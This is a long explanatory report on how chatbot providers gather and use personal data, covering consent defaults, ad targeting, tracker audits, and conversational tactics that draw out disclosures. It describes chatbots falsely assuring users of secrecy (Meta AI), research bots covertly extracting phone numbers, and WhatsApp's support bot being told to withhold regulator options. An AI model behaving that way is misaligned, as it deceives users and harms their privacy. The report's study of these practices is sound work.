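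The assumption that requests are independent may well be wrong, because people differ and repeated requests irritate them. If one person in ten would always give the number and the other nine never would, the first request would succeed 10% of the time, and asking nine more times would not raise that figure. If irritation halved the probability of success after each refusal, starting from 10%, ten requests would get the number only about 19% of the time.

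Other effects could raise the figure. People may tire and give in, as the EDPB expects. Rephrasing may also help the provider, because someone who refuses to name their employer might still answer a question about their commute. The calculation also counts any answer as a success, even a phone number the user invented to stop the questions.

Experiments could show which effects are strongest, but few address this question, and apparently none has deliberately varied how often a chatbot repeats a request. The closest is a trial by Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues (2025), reported in *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information*. Some participants who used openly inquisitive chatbots felt interrogated or gave false or vague answers, and the model that asked least often also obtained the least information. That model differed from the others in other ways too,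 so asking less often may not be why it obtained less.

Evidence from screens is mixed. In Luguri and Strahilevitz's experiment with 1,963 people, those who saw the aggressive dark patterns were almost four times as likely to sign up as the control group, according to Deceptive Patterns. The aggressive version had more steps than the mild one, but it also added a countdown timer, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of persistence. *Dark Patterns in Online Shopping* (2021) has the same problem. Its fictitious shop combined a pop-up on every product page with four other dark patterns.

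In *Designing Consent*, Farronato, Fradkin and Lin (2025) randomised the design of cookie banners in a field experiment. Early results from the project showed no causal effect of more frequent banners on people's choices, but people became more likely over time to close a banner without choosing. The default for a dismissed banner then determines what happens to their data. Ignoring a chatbot's question normally reveals nothing, so a tired user may be better protected in a chat, unless the chatbot withholds its answer until they reply.

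## What happens to consent and refusal in a chatbot?

Forced disclosure and nagging get people to reveal information. Consent covers what a provider may then do with it, and providers settle much of that before the user's first message, through the terms a new user accepts and the settings that are on by default. Later, the chatbot may ask for consent in the middle of a task, and the user may eventually want to withdraw consent, delete the account or complain.

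### Defaults at sign-up

People sign up for a chatbot to get answers, but the provider can also use their messages to build a memory for later chats, train future models and choose advertisements. It can bundle all of these uses into one consent, or it can turn the extra uses on by default and let users refuse them. The second option gives users more freedom, but only if they know the setting exists.

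King, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, compared the terms of six American developers: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They started with each company's main privacy policy as of May 2025, followed its links, and opened new accounts to see which policies the apps displayed. They coded the resulting 28 documents by hand, and a second team member reviewed each person's coding.

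All six developers appeared to train their models on consumers' chats by default. The evidence was weakest for Amazon, whose written policies didn't mention training. King and colleagues relied instead on a notice in its Nova chatbot that Amazon might keep interactions to improve its services, "including AI models". The study covers what companies reserve the right to do, which may be more than they do.

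Reading a company's main privacy policy before accepting it often wasn't enough for users to learn how the company used their chats. For OpenAI alone, King and colleagues had to consult six documents, four of them FAQ pages.

The companies can run a chatbot without training on consumers' chats by default. They generally left business customers' chats out of training unless the customer opted in, and Google did the same for users aged 13 to 18. Developers want consumers' chats because they need fresh text to improve their models, but they could ask for them openly for the same reason.

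Some users would probably let companies train on their chats if asked. Farronato and colleagues studied cookie banners and concluded that many people are happy to accept cookies, but that defaults matter, especially because people are often wrong about what the default is. If chatbot users are similar, training on chats by default will suit some users but will also include others who assume their chats aren't used this way.

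### Who lets users refuse training

Several providers have changed their terms since King and colleagues collected them. The table uses the paper's findings for Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and later information for the other three. Terms also differ by region, so an entry may not apply everywhere.

| Provider and chatbot | Can consumers turn off training on their chats? | How long the provider keeps chats | Date of terms |
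|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon (Nova) | Not specified | Indefinitely | May 2025 |
| Anthropic (Claude) | Yes | Five years with training on, 30 days with it off | July 2026 |
| Google (Gemini) | Yes, but the route is unclear | 18 months by default, three years if a human reviewer has read the chat | May 2025 |
| Meta (Meta AI) | No | As long as Meta considers necessary | Training May 2026, retention May 2025 |
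| Microsoft (Copilot) | Yes | For a limited period | May 2025 |
| OpenAI (ChatGPT) | Yes | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days | August 2026, Europe |

The retention periods have exceptions. King and colleagues found that every developer seemed to keep some chat data indefinitely, mostly for safety investigations or quality checks.

Meta offers users the least choice. Joshi and colleagues report that users of Meta AI can't opt out of training on their chats. People who talk to the assistant through Meta's smart glasses can't turn off the collection of their voice recordings, and can delete them only one at a time. In May 2026, however, Meta added a temporary, text-only mode to WhatsApp for chats that it says it can neither read nor save (Jungco, 2026, *WhatsApp’s Incognito Chat Makes Meta AI Conversations Private*). This presumably rules out training on those chats.

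ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks changes to companies' terms, reports that Microsoft removed explicit wording about opting out of training from its privacy statement and referred readers to a separate document. The opt-out may still exist, but it is now harder for users to check.

Anthropic and OpenAI also have private modes. According to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, the company doesn't train on Claude's incognito chats. ChatGPT's temporary chats neither use nor update its memory. These modes help people who know in advance that a conversation will be sensitive, but someone who starts by asking about a recipe and ends up discussing an eating disorder will have had that conversation in the ordinary mode.

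### Anthropic's consent screen

Until September 2025, Anthropic trained on consumers' chats only if they had opted in. It announced a change on 28 August. According to its *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025), new users would choose during sign-up whether to allow training, and existing users would see a pop-up window. Existing users had until 8 October to accept the new terms and decide about training, and after that they could not continue using Claude without making a selection.

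A screenshot in The Decoder's *Anthropic uses a questionable dark pattern to obtain user consent* shows a large black "Accept" button, a faint "Not now" and a small switch for training that was already on. Anyone who clicked "Accept" without noticing the switch agreed to the training as well as the new terms. The switch works like the pre-ticked boxes on older websites, and it was part of the app's interface rather than the conversation with the chatbot.

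A careful reader could turn off the switch and then accept the terms, so the screen didn't fully bundle the two decisions. But users who allowed training also let Anthropic keep their new and resumed chats for five years instead of 30 days. They couldn't allow training and keep the shorter retention period.

The Decoder points out that OpenAI also had training on by default, quietly and from the start. Anthropic at least showed its existing users a screen asking them to decide, but it could have left the switch off, or offered two equally prominent buttons with neither selected.

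Opting out has limits too. Wheeler (2025), in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*, noted that Anthropic could still process chats that it flagged for safety review or that users submitted as feedback. The company's current help pages confirm this. Rating even one answer with the thumbs-up or thumbs-down button sends Anthropic the entire related conversation. Anthropic may keep that conversation for up to five years and, after removing the link to the user's ID, use it for training.

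### Advertising and separate switches

OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States in February 2026, on its Free and Go plans. According to OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*, users can turn off personalised ads, and a separate switch controls whether past chats and memory help select them. With personalisation off, the current chat still influences which ads appear. OpenAI says it doesn't give advertisers users' chats or memories.

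People on the Free plan can also refuse ads, but they then get fewer messages and lose some tools, such as image generation. OpenAI explains this before they choose. If they refuse ads and later reach a usage limit, ChatGPT may display a banner offering to let them continue by paying for a subscription or turning ads back on. The banner is useful to someone who has run out of messages, but it also reopens a decision they have already made, at the moment when the drawback of refusing ads is greatest.

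In Europe, OpenAI treats some of these uses separately. According to its *Europe privacy policy* (2026), it asks for consent to personalise ads, and people who decline may see generic ads based on information such as the current chat, their location and the time of day. But OpenAI may train on users' chats unless they opt out, so people who don't want this have to find out how to refuse.

Separate switches don't help much if the defaults all favour the provider. The Keyword reports that OpenAI also turned on marketing cookies by default for free users, who can opt out in the settings. A free ChatGPT user who wanted only answers could have to find separate controls for training, memory, advertising and cookies. Anthropic says Claude carries no ads, so it has fewer uses of data to separate.

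### What "yes" covers in a conversation

A chatbot can also ask for consent in its replies. In an invented example, Nora asks for a packing list and mentions that she is moving to Leeds in June for a new job, which she hasn't told her current employer about. The chatbot writes the list and adds, "Shall I remember this?" Nora types "yes".

Neither "remember" nor "this" is precise. Nora probably means that the chatbot should know her moving date the next time she asks about the move. A provider could take her answer to cover much more:

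- saving the new job as well as the date, and keeping both after June
- mentioning the job in an unrelated chat, perhaps while Nora is sharing her screen with a colleague
- adding her destination to a web search that the chatbot sends to another company
- using the move to select an ad for a removals firm
- training a future model on the conversation

Some of these uses already exist. According to an OpenAI help page quoted by King and colleagues, ChatGPT can use memories in the queries it sends to outside search providers. OpenAI also says memories can inform ads if the user's relevant settings are on. In such a system, Nora's "yes" wouldn't be the only permission involved, because the settings govern these other uses. But her answer would create the saved note those uses draw on, and she may never have opened the settings.

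The chatbot could unbundle the exchange by asking, "Shall I save your moving date so I can use it in later chats about the move?" If Nora agreed, the app would show her the exact note, "moving in June", with a button to delete it. The note would leave out her new job and the conversation she still has to have with her employer. Her answer would not affect whether her data was used for training or advertising. If she said no, she would still have her packing list.

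The provider would also have to keep the question separate from others. If the chatbot asked, "Shall I remember this and draft your change-of-address letter?", a quick "yes please" might refer only to the letter. On a consent screen, the company knows which button the user pressed and the text beside it, but in a chat the model has to interpret the reply and may word its question differently each time. A fixed confirmation from the app would reduce both problems.

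Asking users about every use of their data in every conversation would be tiresome, and they might start agreeing just to get on with the task. Farronato and colleagues found that a single choice in the browser left people much better off than choosing cookies site by site. Similarly, chatbot users could decide about training and advertising once for the whole account, and the chatbot could then ask during conversations only about particular facts it proposes to save.

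Even the vague question Nora is asked gives her more say than some products do, because they may save details about users without ever asking. King and colleagues found that personalisation was on by default in Copilot and ChatGPT, and that Copilot recalled "key details" such as a user's name, interests and goals across conversations.

### Changing one's mind

Withdrawing consent to training usually affects only future training. According to Anthropic's *How do I change my model improvement privacy settings?*, turning the setting off keeps new and stored chats out of future training runs, but not out of runs already under way or models already trained. This limit isn't necessarily obstruction, because a trained model doesn't store a chat as a file that someone can erase. But it makes the default more important, since a user who takes six months to find the setting can't fully undo the training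 done in the meantime.

Deleting data is harder when the chatbot belongs to a larger group of products. Joshi and colleagues note that Meta can train its AI on information from Facebook and Instagram accounts and on WhatsApp metadata, such as whom people talk to and how often. Users can do little to avoid this except delete their accounts on all the services. Google keeps "some information" about a person's use of its services until they delete their entire Google Account, even if they delete their data from one product.

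Bösch and colleagues called accounts that users can't delete "immortal". Users can delete an account that a chatbot shares with other products, but they lose access to those products too. Someone who wants to remove what they told Gemini may depend on the same Google Account for email and family photos. A company may have good reasons to keep a shared record, such as securing a login that works across its products, but that wouldn't explain why it couldn't delete the chatbot's data separately.

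The opposite problem is deletion that the user didn't want. A researcher, whom Joshi and colleagues identify as Bucher, lost two years of work after switching off ChatGPT's "data consent" option, apparently to restrict how OpenAI used the data. This is a form of bundling, because withdrawing consent for the company to use the conversations also removed the user's access to them.

A provider can let users refuse training without deleting their chats. When a Claude user turns off training, Anthropic says it stops using their "previously stored" chats in future training runs, which implies that the chats can remain available. Bucher's loss is a single case and may have resulted from a badly explained control. It could still discourage others from refusing, since people who hear about it may hesitate to change a privacy setting in an account that holds their work.

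### WhatsApp's support chatbot

A user who can't find the right control may ask a support chatbot for help, and the provider decides what the chatbot may tell them. In October 2026, WhatsApp accidentally revealed some of those decisions by including instructions for its support chatbot in help-page code that browsers didn't display. Redact, which sells data-deletion software, noticed the text on 8 October, then read all 545 pages linked from the help centre. It found 102 hidden blocks on 80 of them, according to The Hacker News' *WhatsApp Hid Instructions in Help Pages* (2026).

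Most of the blocks were routine. They cleared up confusing terms or directed questions to the right page, and one protected users by telling the chatbot never to suggest entering a false age. The block that attracted most attention concerned people who wanted to delete their accounts after losing their phone or number. WhatsApp allows deletion only from inside the app on the user's main phone. Everyone else has to wait 30 days if the account has been deactivated, or otherwise until it has been inactive for a set period, generally 120 days but 365 in the United States.

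WhatsApp told the chatbot to explain these waiting periods. *WhatsApp's Hidden Notes Told AI Not to Recommend a Regulator* (Saltman, 2026) reproduces the next instruction: "Do not recommend contacting any Data Protection Authority, regulator, or supervisory authority." WhatsApp also told the chatbot not to suggest that the company could delete the account manually, and not to recommend using a different phone with an active number. The phone instruction may have an innocent explanation, since a phone with another number might not give access to the old account.

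A second block applied when a user mentioned lawyers, courts or legal action. WhatsApp told the chatbot to refer them to a qualified legal professional and not to cite privacy laws such as the GDPR, even if the user brought them up. Yet the company tells users in its European privacy policy that they can complain to the Irish Data Protection Commission or another competent authority.

WhatsApp told WIRED that a bug had caused the text to appear on the pages and that it had fixed the bug. Rijo (2026), in *WhatsApp help pages hid 102 AI orders, one barring regulator referrals*, reports that the blocks disappeared between 15 and 18 October. A spokesperson said the company wanted these chatbots to focus on helping people use WhatsApp and not to give legal advice.

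That is a reasonable defence of much of the second block, since language models can get the law wrong and a company has good reason not to let a support bot argue about its liability. It is a weaker defence of the first block, because telling someone that a regulator accepts complaints requires no interpretation of the law. WhatsApp already does so in its own policy, and the chatbot could have given the same sentence and a link.

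Nobody outside WhatsApp seems to know whether the chatbot followed the instructions, because Redact examined the text on the pages and not the bot's replies. Researchers can usually see what a chatbot writes but not what its provider told it to do. The instructions are strong evidence of what WhatsApp wanted from the chatbot, but not of how many users missed out on useful advice. There is also no fair way to rank WhatsApp against other companies, because their support bots may have similar instructions that no bug has exposed.

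Obstruction on a website is often visible, as with a long form or a cancellation page with too many steps. A support chatbot can obstruct people by leaving out an option while giving an answer that sounds helpful and complete. Someone who has lost their phone and learns that they must wait up to a year has no reason to suspect that the chatbot has instructions not to mention a regulator. They would have to know about the regulator already or look for it in the privacy policy.

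## How are users misled about why their data is wanted and where it goes?

WhatsApp's hidden instructions were mostly about what its support chatbot should leave out. Chatbots can also mislead people through what they write about personal data, including why they need it and who will see it.

### False reasons, partial reasons and false assurances

Suppose a tenant asks a chatbot to draft a letter about a broken boiler, and it replies that it could help better if it knew the tenant's income. This is a false reason, because the letter would be the same at any income. If the tenant had asked for a monthly budget, the chatbot would need the figure and the reason would be true, but it would be partial if the company also used the income to choose ads and the chatbot didn't mention that. If the tenant hesitated and the chatbot wrote "this stays between us", that would be a false assurance at any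 company that lets staff read chats.

A tester can test whether a chatbot's reason for requesting a detail is false by comparing its answers with and without that detail. A reason that is true but incomplete is harder to catch, because the company's other uses of the data don't appear in the conversation. Joshi and colleagues, who call this practice Disguised Data Collection, point out that users don't know how much data personalisation requires, so users can't tell whether a company is personalising answers or building "a behavioral dossier". Investigators can check a chatbot's assurances about data against the company's terms or against the data that leaves the user's browser.

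### What the model doesn't know

A language model can produce all of these statements without any information about its provider's data practices. Phrases like "so I can help you better" are common in polite customer service, so the model may attach one to a question whether or not the answer would help. It may have instructions to personalise its replies but no information about the software that selects ads. Friends usually agree to keep a secret when asked, so a model that imitates human conversation is likely to agree too. Training that rewards warmth probably makes this more likely.

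A model that learned the company's terms in training could still give an outdated answer, because companies change their terms after training ends. Unless the provider puts current facts in the system prompt or lets the model look them up, whether the model answers privacy questions accurately depends partly on luck.

The model has no access to the facts it misstates in such a reply, so it would be odd to call the reply a lie. But the provider knows its own practices and can correct the reply. It could instruct the model never to promise confidentiality, or have the app show a fixed notice whenever a user asks who can read the chat.

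The look of the app makes a false assurance easier to believe. Joshi and colleagues argue that the chat format is a design choice that suggests privacy, because it resembles the apps people use to message friends, with two parties taking turns and nobody else in view. Employees working on safety, products or research may have access to the chat logs, but the screen rarely shows this. The argument is based on the design, and they didn't measure how much the layout alone affects what users believe.

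### Meta AI's promise and its share button

When CDT's researchers said they wanted to tell Meta AI a secret, it replied, "your secret's safe with me". When they asked it to promise, it wrote, "Cross my heart, won't tell a soul." Yet Meta trains its models on these chats, and human contractors can review photos and videos that users share with the assistant.

The researchers had asked Meta AI directly whether it would tell anyone, and it could have answered in one sentence that Meta stores chats and may use them. This is true even if the exchange was banter, as Meta AI's earlier invitation to "spill the tea" might suggest. This was a single exploratory test, so it's unclear how often Meta AI makes such promises.

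In a separate case from 2025, Meta AI's "share" button misled some users about who could see their conversations. Joshi and colleagues cite a BBC report about users who pressed it, perhaps meaning to send a conversation to one person or a few. This also made the conversation discoverable by anyone, which many didn't realise. People often use "share" to mean sending something to a person they choose, so the label gave little warning. Some users may have wanted an audience, and the number who misunderstood is unclear.

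### Advertising

Companies can also use what people tell a chatbot to target ads. Meta has done so since 16 December 2025, according to Proton's *Meta is using private AI chats for ads* (2025). Proton sells a competing AI assistant, but Meta itself had announced the change in October 2025, in a notice about improving recommendations. Someone who asks Meta AI about baby names might see ads for prams on Instagram.

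In June 2026 Meta announced that, from July, it would use people's activity on other companies' sites and apps to personalise their feeds and Meta AI's replies in the United States and several other countries. It already used this activity to choose ads. Users can turn the personalisation off, but Meta will still collect the data (Gangwar, 2026, *Meta now wants to use your activity from other websites*). A user who turns it off could easily assume that the collection stops too.

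In November 2024, Privacy International's *From chatbots to adbots* noted that OpenAI wasn't then interested in putting ads in ChatGPT, but advised readers to take this "with a pinch of salt". OpenAI began testing ads fifteen months later. By the end of August 2026, they were bringing in revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). OpenAI extended the ads to a total of 89 countries in October, when its *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* reported that more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns.

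The ads appear below ChatGPT's answers. To choose one, OpenAI considers the "context and intent of the current conversation", the ad's text, the page it links to and the advertiser's hints about suitable contexts. In an example from Help Net Security's *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about*, the ad shown to someone who asks for help choosing a mattress may depend on that question, their rough location and their device.

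If ChatGPT asked a user about their budget and whether they had back pain, the answers could improve both its advice and the choice of ad. ChatGPT would probably give only the advice as its reason for asking. There is no public evidence that OpenAI trains or instructs ChatGPT to ask questions for the benefit of advertisers. The company explains on its help pages that conversations influence ads, but someone answering a question about back pain is unlikely to have read those pages.

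Even if advertisers never receive people's chats, they could still learn something from a click, because someone who clicks an ad aimed at conversations about debt has probably been discussing debt. The same is true of search ads, although people often tell a chatbot more than they would type into a search box.

Under a revised privacy policy, OpenAI may receive purchase information from advertisers and give user data to marketing partners to help target ads on other platforms, according to EMARKETER's *OpenAI expands user data sharing as ChatGPT ad ambitions grow*. A spokesperson said the company doesn't share conversations but may share "limited identifiers". In an email about the policy on 30 April 2026, OpenAI told users that conversations "are private and are not shared with marketing partners", according to askhoma's *OpenAI Enables Marketing Cookies by Default for Free ChatGPT Users*,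 a repost of a WIRED story.

### Tracing a prompt out of the browser

Outsiders can partly test an assurance like that, because much of what a website sends to other companies passes through the user's browser. A tracker is code from another company, such as Google or Meta, that a site includes to measure visits or advertising. It commonly sends that company the page's title and address, often with a cookie that identifies the browser. On a shop's website, the title might be "Men's Running Shoes", but many chatbots give each conversation its own page and generate the title from what the user typed, so the same code can send out a summary of a private question.

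Bekos, Tsouvalas and colleagues (2026), in *Penny for Your Prompts*, audited 42 chat platforms in May 2026. They opened accounts, accepted all cookies and typed prepared prompts, including a request for a dentist in a particular neighbourhood. They also moved between conversations, because such actions often trigger trackers. Then they searched the outgoing traffic for the prompt or the conversation's title, ignoring data that went to the platform's own company or to services such as payment processors.

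Twenty-one of the 42 platforms sent conversation titles to trackers, and nine sent the user's exact prompt. Eight of the 17 platforms that specialised in education, health or law sent titles. The prompts that reached trackers included one about anxiety and trouble sleeping, typed into a health chatbot, and one about immigration status, typed into a legal chatbot.

On 15 of the 21 platforms, the same company received both conversation content and the user's email address. Some platforms sent the address as a hash, a scrambled code. A given address always produces the same hash, so a tracker can still use it to recognise someone across websites. AI Lawyer, a legal assistant, sent the conversation title and the email address together in single requests to Meta and to ByteDance, TikTok's parent company.

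Bekos and colleagues repeated the test on nine general-purpose platforms to find out what triggered the leaks, using a modified browser that logs every operation a script performs. They submitted a prompt, opened an older conversation, deleted one, scrolled and clicked an unrelated button, each in a separate session. Six platforms leaked a title or prompt as soon as the researchers submitted the prompt. All nine leaked when the researchers opened an older conversation, because trackers treat that as a new page view.

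You.com put the prompt in the page's address, where any tracker that reads addresses could collect it. Microsoft's Clarity, a tool that lets site owners replay a visit, captured the prompt from the text box on ZenoChat and Writesonic before the chat had a title.

Most of this was probably accidental. The trackers worked as they do on any website, and their owners designed them for pages whose titles reveal little. But the providers chose to install them, and Bekos and colleagues found several platforms whose privacy notices ruled out selling or sharing data for targeted advertising, even though advertising trackers on their pages collected conversation content.

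After the researchers notified the platforms, TheLawGPT corrected its tracker's settings. Six others acknowledged the message or passed it on to the relevant team.

### ChatGPT's titles

ChatGPT was one of the 21 platforms. Bekos and colleagues recorded it sending conversation titles to Meta between 6 and 20 May, less than three weeks after OpenAI's email. LeakyLM, a report that researchers at IMDEA Networks published the same month, describes ChatGPT sending titles to Google Analytics when people used free accounts.

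Even without the rest of the conversation, a title can reveal that someone has asked about a miscarriage or a bankruptcy, and Meta is one of the world's largest advertising companies. OpenAI might not count an analytics service as a marketing partner, but many people who read that their conversations were private would have assumed that Meta couldn't see what they were about. Bekos and colleagues confirmed that OpenAI and xAI, whose chatbot Grok had leaked titles to Google, later removed the trackers.

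An earlier audit found less data leaking from ChatGPT. In *Tracking Conversations*, Jazlan, Vekaria and colleagues (2026) sent the prompt "pregnancy test near me" to 20 chatbots and stopped recording once the answer was complete. On ChatGPT, they saw an identifier for the chat reach another company, but no words from the prompt. They may have stopped too early to see chat titles leak, which often happens only when a user returns to an older conversation. OpenAI may also have changed its trackers between the two audits.

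### What refusing cookies changes

Bekos and colleagues accepted every cookie request, so their results don't show what happens to people who refuse. Oliveira, Sanchez and colleagues, many of them also at IMDEA Networks, examined this in *Prompt like a Butterfly, Sting like a Tracker* (September 2026), which covers nine services' websites and the Android apps that eight of them offer. They inspected the software and recorded its traffic while varying consent choices, subscriptions and privacy settings.

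Researchers identified 44 outside organisations, and every service included at least one advertising or tracking company. Six websites and three apps disclosed material from conversations, such as titles, prompts, screenshots or chat addresses. Some trackers started only after a user accepted non-essential cookies, so refusing them reduced exposure.

Refusing cookies helped more on some services than on others. According to LeakyLM, which covers four of them in more detail, refusing cookies on Grok stopped data from going to Meta and TikTok, but Google Analytics still received the conversation's title and web address. ChatGPT sent conversation titles from free accounts to Google Analytics whether or not the user refused cookies. On Claude, refusing stopped the advertising trackers, but Intercom, which runs the site's customer-support window, still received the user's email address and the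 chat's web address, even if the user never opened that window. A "reject" button that stops only some trackers can itself mislead users about where their data goes.

The table compares the four audits.

| Audit | Products | What the researchers varied | What reached other companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jazlan and colleagues | 20 websites | Normal and private modes | Chat addresses or identifiers from 15, readable chat text from three |
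| LeakyLM | Four websites | Cookie choices, account types, privacy modes | Chat addresses from all four, titles from ChatGPT and Grok |
| Bekos and colleagues | 42 websites | Email provider, actions within the chat | Titles from 21, exact prompts from nine |
| Oliveira and colleagues | Nine websites, eight Android apps | Consent, subscriptions, privacy settings | Conversation material from six websites and three apps |

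A chat's address matters most when anyone who has it can open the page. Grok conversations were accessible this way by default, and people without an account couldn't make theirs private. A tracker that received the address could in principle have read the whole chat. The IMDEA paper LeakyLM reports no evidence that any tracker did so.

ndurner, in *LeakyLM*, a critique that shares the report's title, objects that its framing is more dramatic than its strongest evidence supports. Only Grok and some configurations of Perplexity, ndurner argues, sent out addresses that could have given access to a conversation. For ChatGPT and Claude, the evidence concerns titles, addresses and identifiers. That is a fair correction about access, although a title still reveals what a conversation is about.

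Private modes protected users more than their notices promised. Jazlan and colleagues saw no conversation content or user identity reach another company from any private chat, even though the notices mainly cover storage, training and personalisation, not tracking. The IMDEA researchers, however, write that leaks occurred "regardless of whether you used private or incognito mode". They may partly mean the browser's incognito window, which doesn't change how the chatbot's website works.

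Privacy policies were a poor guide to where users' data went. Jazlan and colleagues found that eight of the 20 policies didn't name the companies that appeared in the traffic. ChatOn, SeaArt and Genspark named some recipients but omitted Microsoft Clarity, which had received readable text from their users' chats. A partial list may mislead readers more than a vague description, because they are likely to assume the list is complete.

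### What a browser can't see

These audits record only what leaves the user's browser. A provider can also send data to an advertising company from its own servers, where outside researchers and ad blockers can't detect it. The IMDEA researchers couldn't observe such transfers, but they found signs of them in a settings file that Claude's website loads. Anthropic had configured the site to forward information about users' activity to eleven advertising and marketing services if the user accepted non-essential cookies. The settings allowed email addresses through but blocked conversation titles.

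How a company uses chat data internally is even harder to observe. Jazlan and colleagues found that Gemini, Meta AI and Duck.ai contacted no outside companies. Duck.ai, from the search company DuckDuckGo, removes users' internet addresses before passing their questions to the companies that run the models. Google and Meta have less need for outside trackers because they run their own advertising businesses. Meta AI therefore gets the same result as Duck.ai, which was built to avoid tracking, even though Meta uses its chats to target ads. The IMDEA researchers left Meta AI, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot out of LeakyLM for this reason.

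Researchers studying how companies use chat data internally mostly have to rely on what the companies write. IAPP's *New study maps the privacy gap in consumer AI* describes a comparison of the policies and interfaces of ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek, including whether the companies may train on conversations, have people review them or make money from them. Such a comparison can't show how many chats a company's staff read or which details the company adds to a user's profile. Researchers would need access to the company's systems and records to find that out.

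## Which ways of drawing out personal information are new to conversation?

A web form can demand a personal detail, ask for it again or give a misleading reason for collecting it. A chatbot can also draw out the detail by sympathising with the user, guessing wrong about them or bringing up something they said last month. A fixed screen can't do this because these tactics depend on what the user has written.

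Friends and doctors do most of these things too, often out of kindness, so these moves aren't privacy dark patterns in themselves.

### Trading confidences

Maya, an invented user, asks a chatbot for a half-marathon training plan and mentions that she has been sleeping badly. It replies, "I lie awake worrying too. What's on your mind?", and she writes that she may lose her job.

A chatbot can draw out personal information through reciprocity, the tendency to answer empathy or another's disclosure with a disclosure of one's own, even when it describes an experience it hasn't had. Psychologists had described this tendency between people by the early 1970s. In *Intimate Exchanges*, Moon (2000) found that reciprocity also affected whether people revealed intimate information to a computer, even though the computer disclosed only technical facts about itself, such as its performance.

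Later chatbots could disclose things about themselves. *Before Bringing It Up* (Guo, He and Quan, 2026) describes a three-week study by Lee and colleagues (2020) in which a chatbot's disclosures encouraged people to disclose more deeply. But in *From Small Talk to Rapport* (2026), people who worked with a robot that disclosed a lot about itself disclosed less overall than people whose robot disclosed little. Both groups revealed more when the robot prompted them, so prompting may matter more than the robot's own disclosure. According to *Dynamic In-Group Persona Generation for Enhancing Human-AI Rapport* (2026), the benefits reported in earlier studies depend on whether the chatbot's disclosure is relevant and seems appropriate.

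Companion chatbots, which act as a friend or partner, exchange confidences with users most openly. The manufactured intimacy that Hiniker and colleagues found imitates the way people grow close when one person risks revealing something and the other accepts it.

*Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) reports that people revealed personal information in more than 35% of turns when they treated ChatGPT as a companion, and in 18–20% when they used it as an adviser or assistant. People may turn to a companion because they already want to confide, so the gap doesn't show that the design caused the disclosures. What they confide may also have few protections. Two companion apps, Linky and Nomi, stated that data could be used for "any purpose", according to *Playing Games with My Heart* (2026).

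The closest screen pattern is an emotional appeal, such as Facebook's message that friends "will miss you". Such an appeal can make users feel guilty, but it can't respond to what they confide next.

### Personal questions out of nowhere

Maya thanks the chatbot for the training plan. The chatbot asks, "Can I ask you something? Are you happy with your partner?", and she starts to explain.

Shi and colleagues call this "unprompted intimacy probing", and it probably works because people try to be polite. In a brochure on recognising attempts to extract information, the FBI (2015) lists habits that a skilled questioner can exploit, including a desire to be polite, even to strangers, and a tendency to answer truthfully when a question seems honest. People are also polite to computers, as Hiniker and colleagues note, and often deny that they are.

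A chatbot can choose a personal question to suit the user, who may feel rude ignoring it. The closest equivalent on a screen is an optional box in a sign-up form, but everyone sees the same box, and people don't feel rude leaving it empty.

### Small steps and good timing

Maya asks a chatbot about running shoes, and it asks what she can afford, then about her monthly budget. By the end she has told it about her credit card debt, which she wouldn't have mentioned if it had asked about that first.

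Altman and Taylor's social penetration theory (1973) holds that relationships deepen as people disclose information about more subjects and in more intimate detail. Moon found that the sequence of an exchange also affected people's intimate disclosures to a computer. For *Power of Words* (2025), Zhang, Bai and colleagues built research chatbots that covertly sought personal details. When one participant wanted help managing their time before final exams, the chatbot built rapport, offered personalised reminders and got their phone number.

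A chatbot can ask easy questions first and leave the phone number for last. A long web form can do the same, but its users know throughout that they are filling in a form. In a chat, each question seems to follow from the last answer, so users have no obvious point at which to object.

The steps can also be spread over days. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people discussed relationship advice with a chatbot on five consecutive days. How close they felt to it depended more on the repeated conversations than on whether it personalised its replies. A provider may therefore not need an elaborate strategy to create the conditions for intimate disclosures.

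A chatbot can also adapt its approach to the user's mood. It gives Maya quick, funny replies when she is cheerful, but when she writes at midnight after an argument at home, it slows down and gently asks what happened.

People tend to be indiscreet when they are emotional, according to *Elicitation* (2021), a leaflet from the US Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA). Safety Blackmail exploits the same weakness on a website, but a website can't change its tone when a user describes an argument they've had. One of the chatbots that Zhang and colleagues built estimated from the conversation how willing someone was to share, then adjusted its approach accordingly.

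There seems to be no public evidence that commercial chatbots adapt in this way to collect data. Most people would want a gentler reply when they are upset, so a change of tone alone isn't a warning sign. A better warning sign is a question about a private matter that isn't relevant to the advice.

### Guesses that invite a correction

The chatbot tells Maya, "I've fitted your runs around your office hours." She replies that she works nights as a nurse at the children's hospital, not in an office.

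The FBI lists the tendency to correct others among exploitable habits. Maya has a good reason to make her correction, because it improves her training plan, but she also names her workplace, which the plan doesn't need. The screen equivalent is a form with a wrong detail already filled in. Correcting the form only replaces one entry with another, whereas people who correct a chatbot often explain themselves.

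A correct guess may draw out even more. *Eliciting human intelligence* (2016), a doctoral thesis, tested the methods of Hanns Scharff, a Second World War interrogator, on volunteers who played informants. Interviewers who offered correct claims for them to confirm learned more than those who mixed correct and incorrect claims or asked direct questions. Informants who heard only correct claims underestimated how much new information they had revealed, while those asked direct questions overestimated it. A similar experiment in *Eliciting Intelligence Using the Scharff-Technique* (May, Granhag and Oleszkiewicz, 2014) found that correct claims were better at hiding what the interviewer wanted to know.

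This is consistent with the chatbot tests, in which deliberately making wrong assumptions was the least successful of four approaches that Zhang and colleagues used to get a particular kind of information. A chatbot that remembers its users has less need to use this approach.

### Remembering

Three weeks later, Maya asks for a pasta recipe. The chatbot gives her one and adds, "Did things settle down with your manager?", so she tells it about a redundancy meeting.

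People can feel cared for when a chatbot remembers what they have told it. Guo and colleagues interviewed eight users of AI companions and other chatbots about memory, and one praised a companion for asking whether the jasmine she had made last time had dried yet. Two days after she had been in a low mood, it asked if she was okay while she was happily singing karaoke. Another user described a companion that kept returning to the details of a painful experience despite attempts to move on. A third had started a new conversation to keep a personal problem out of it.

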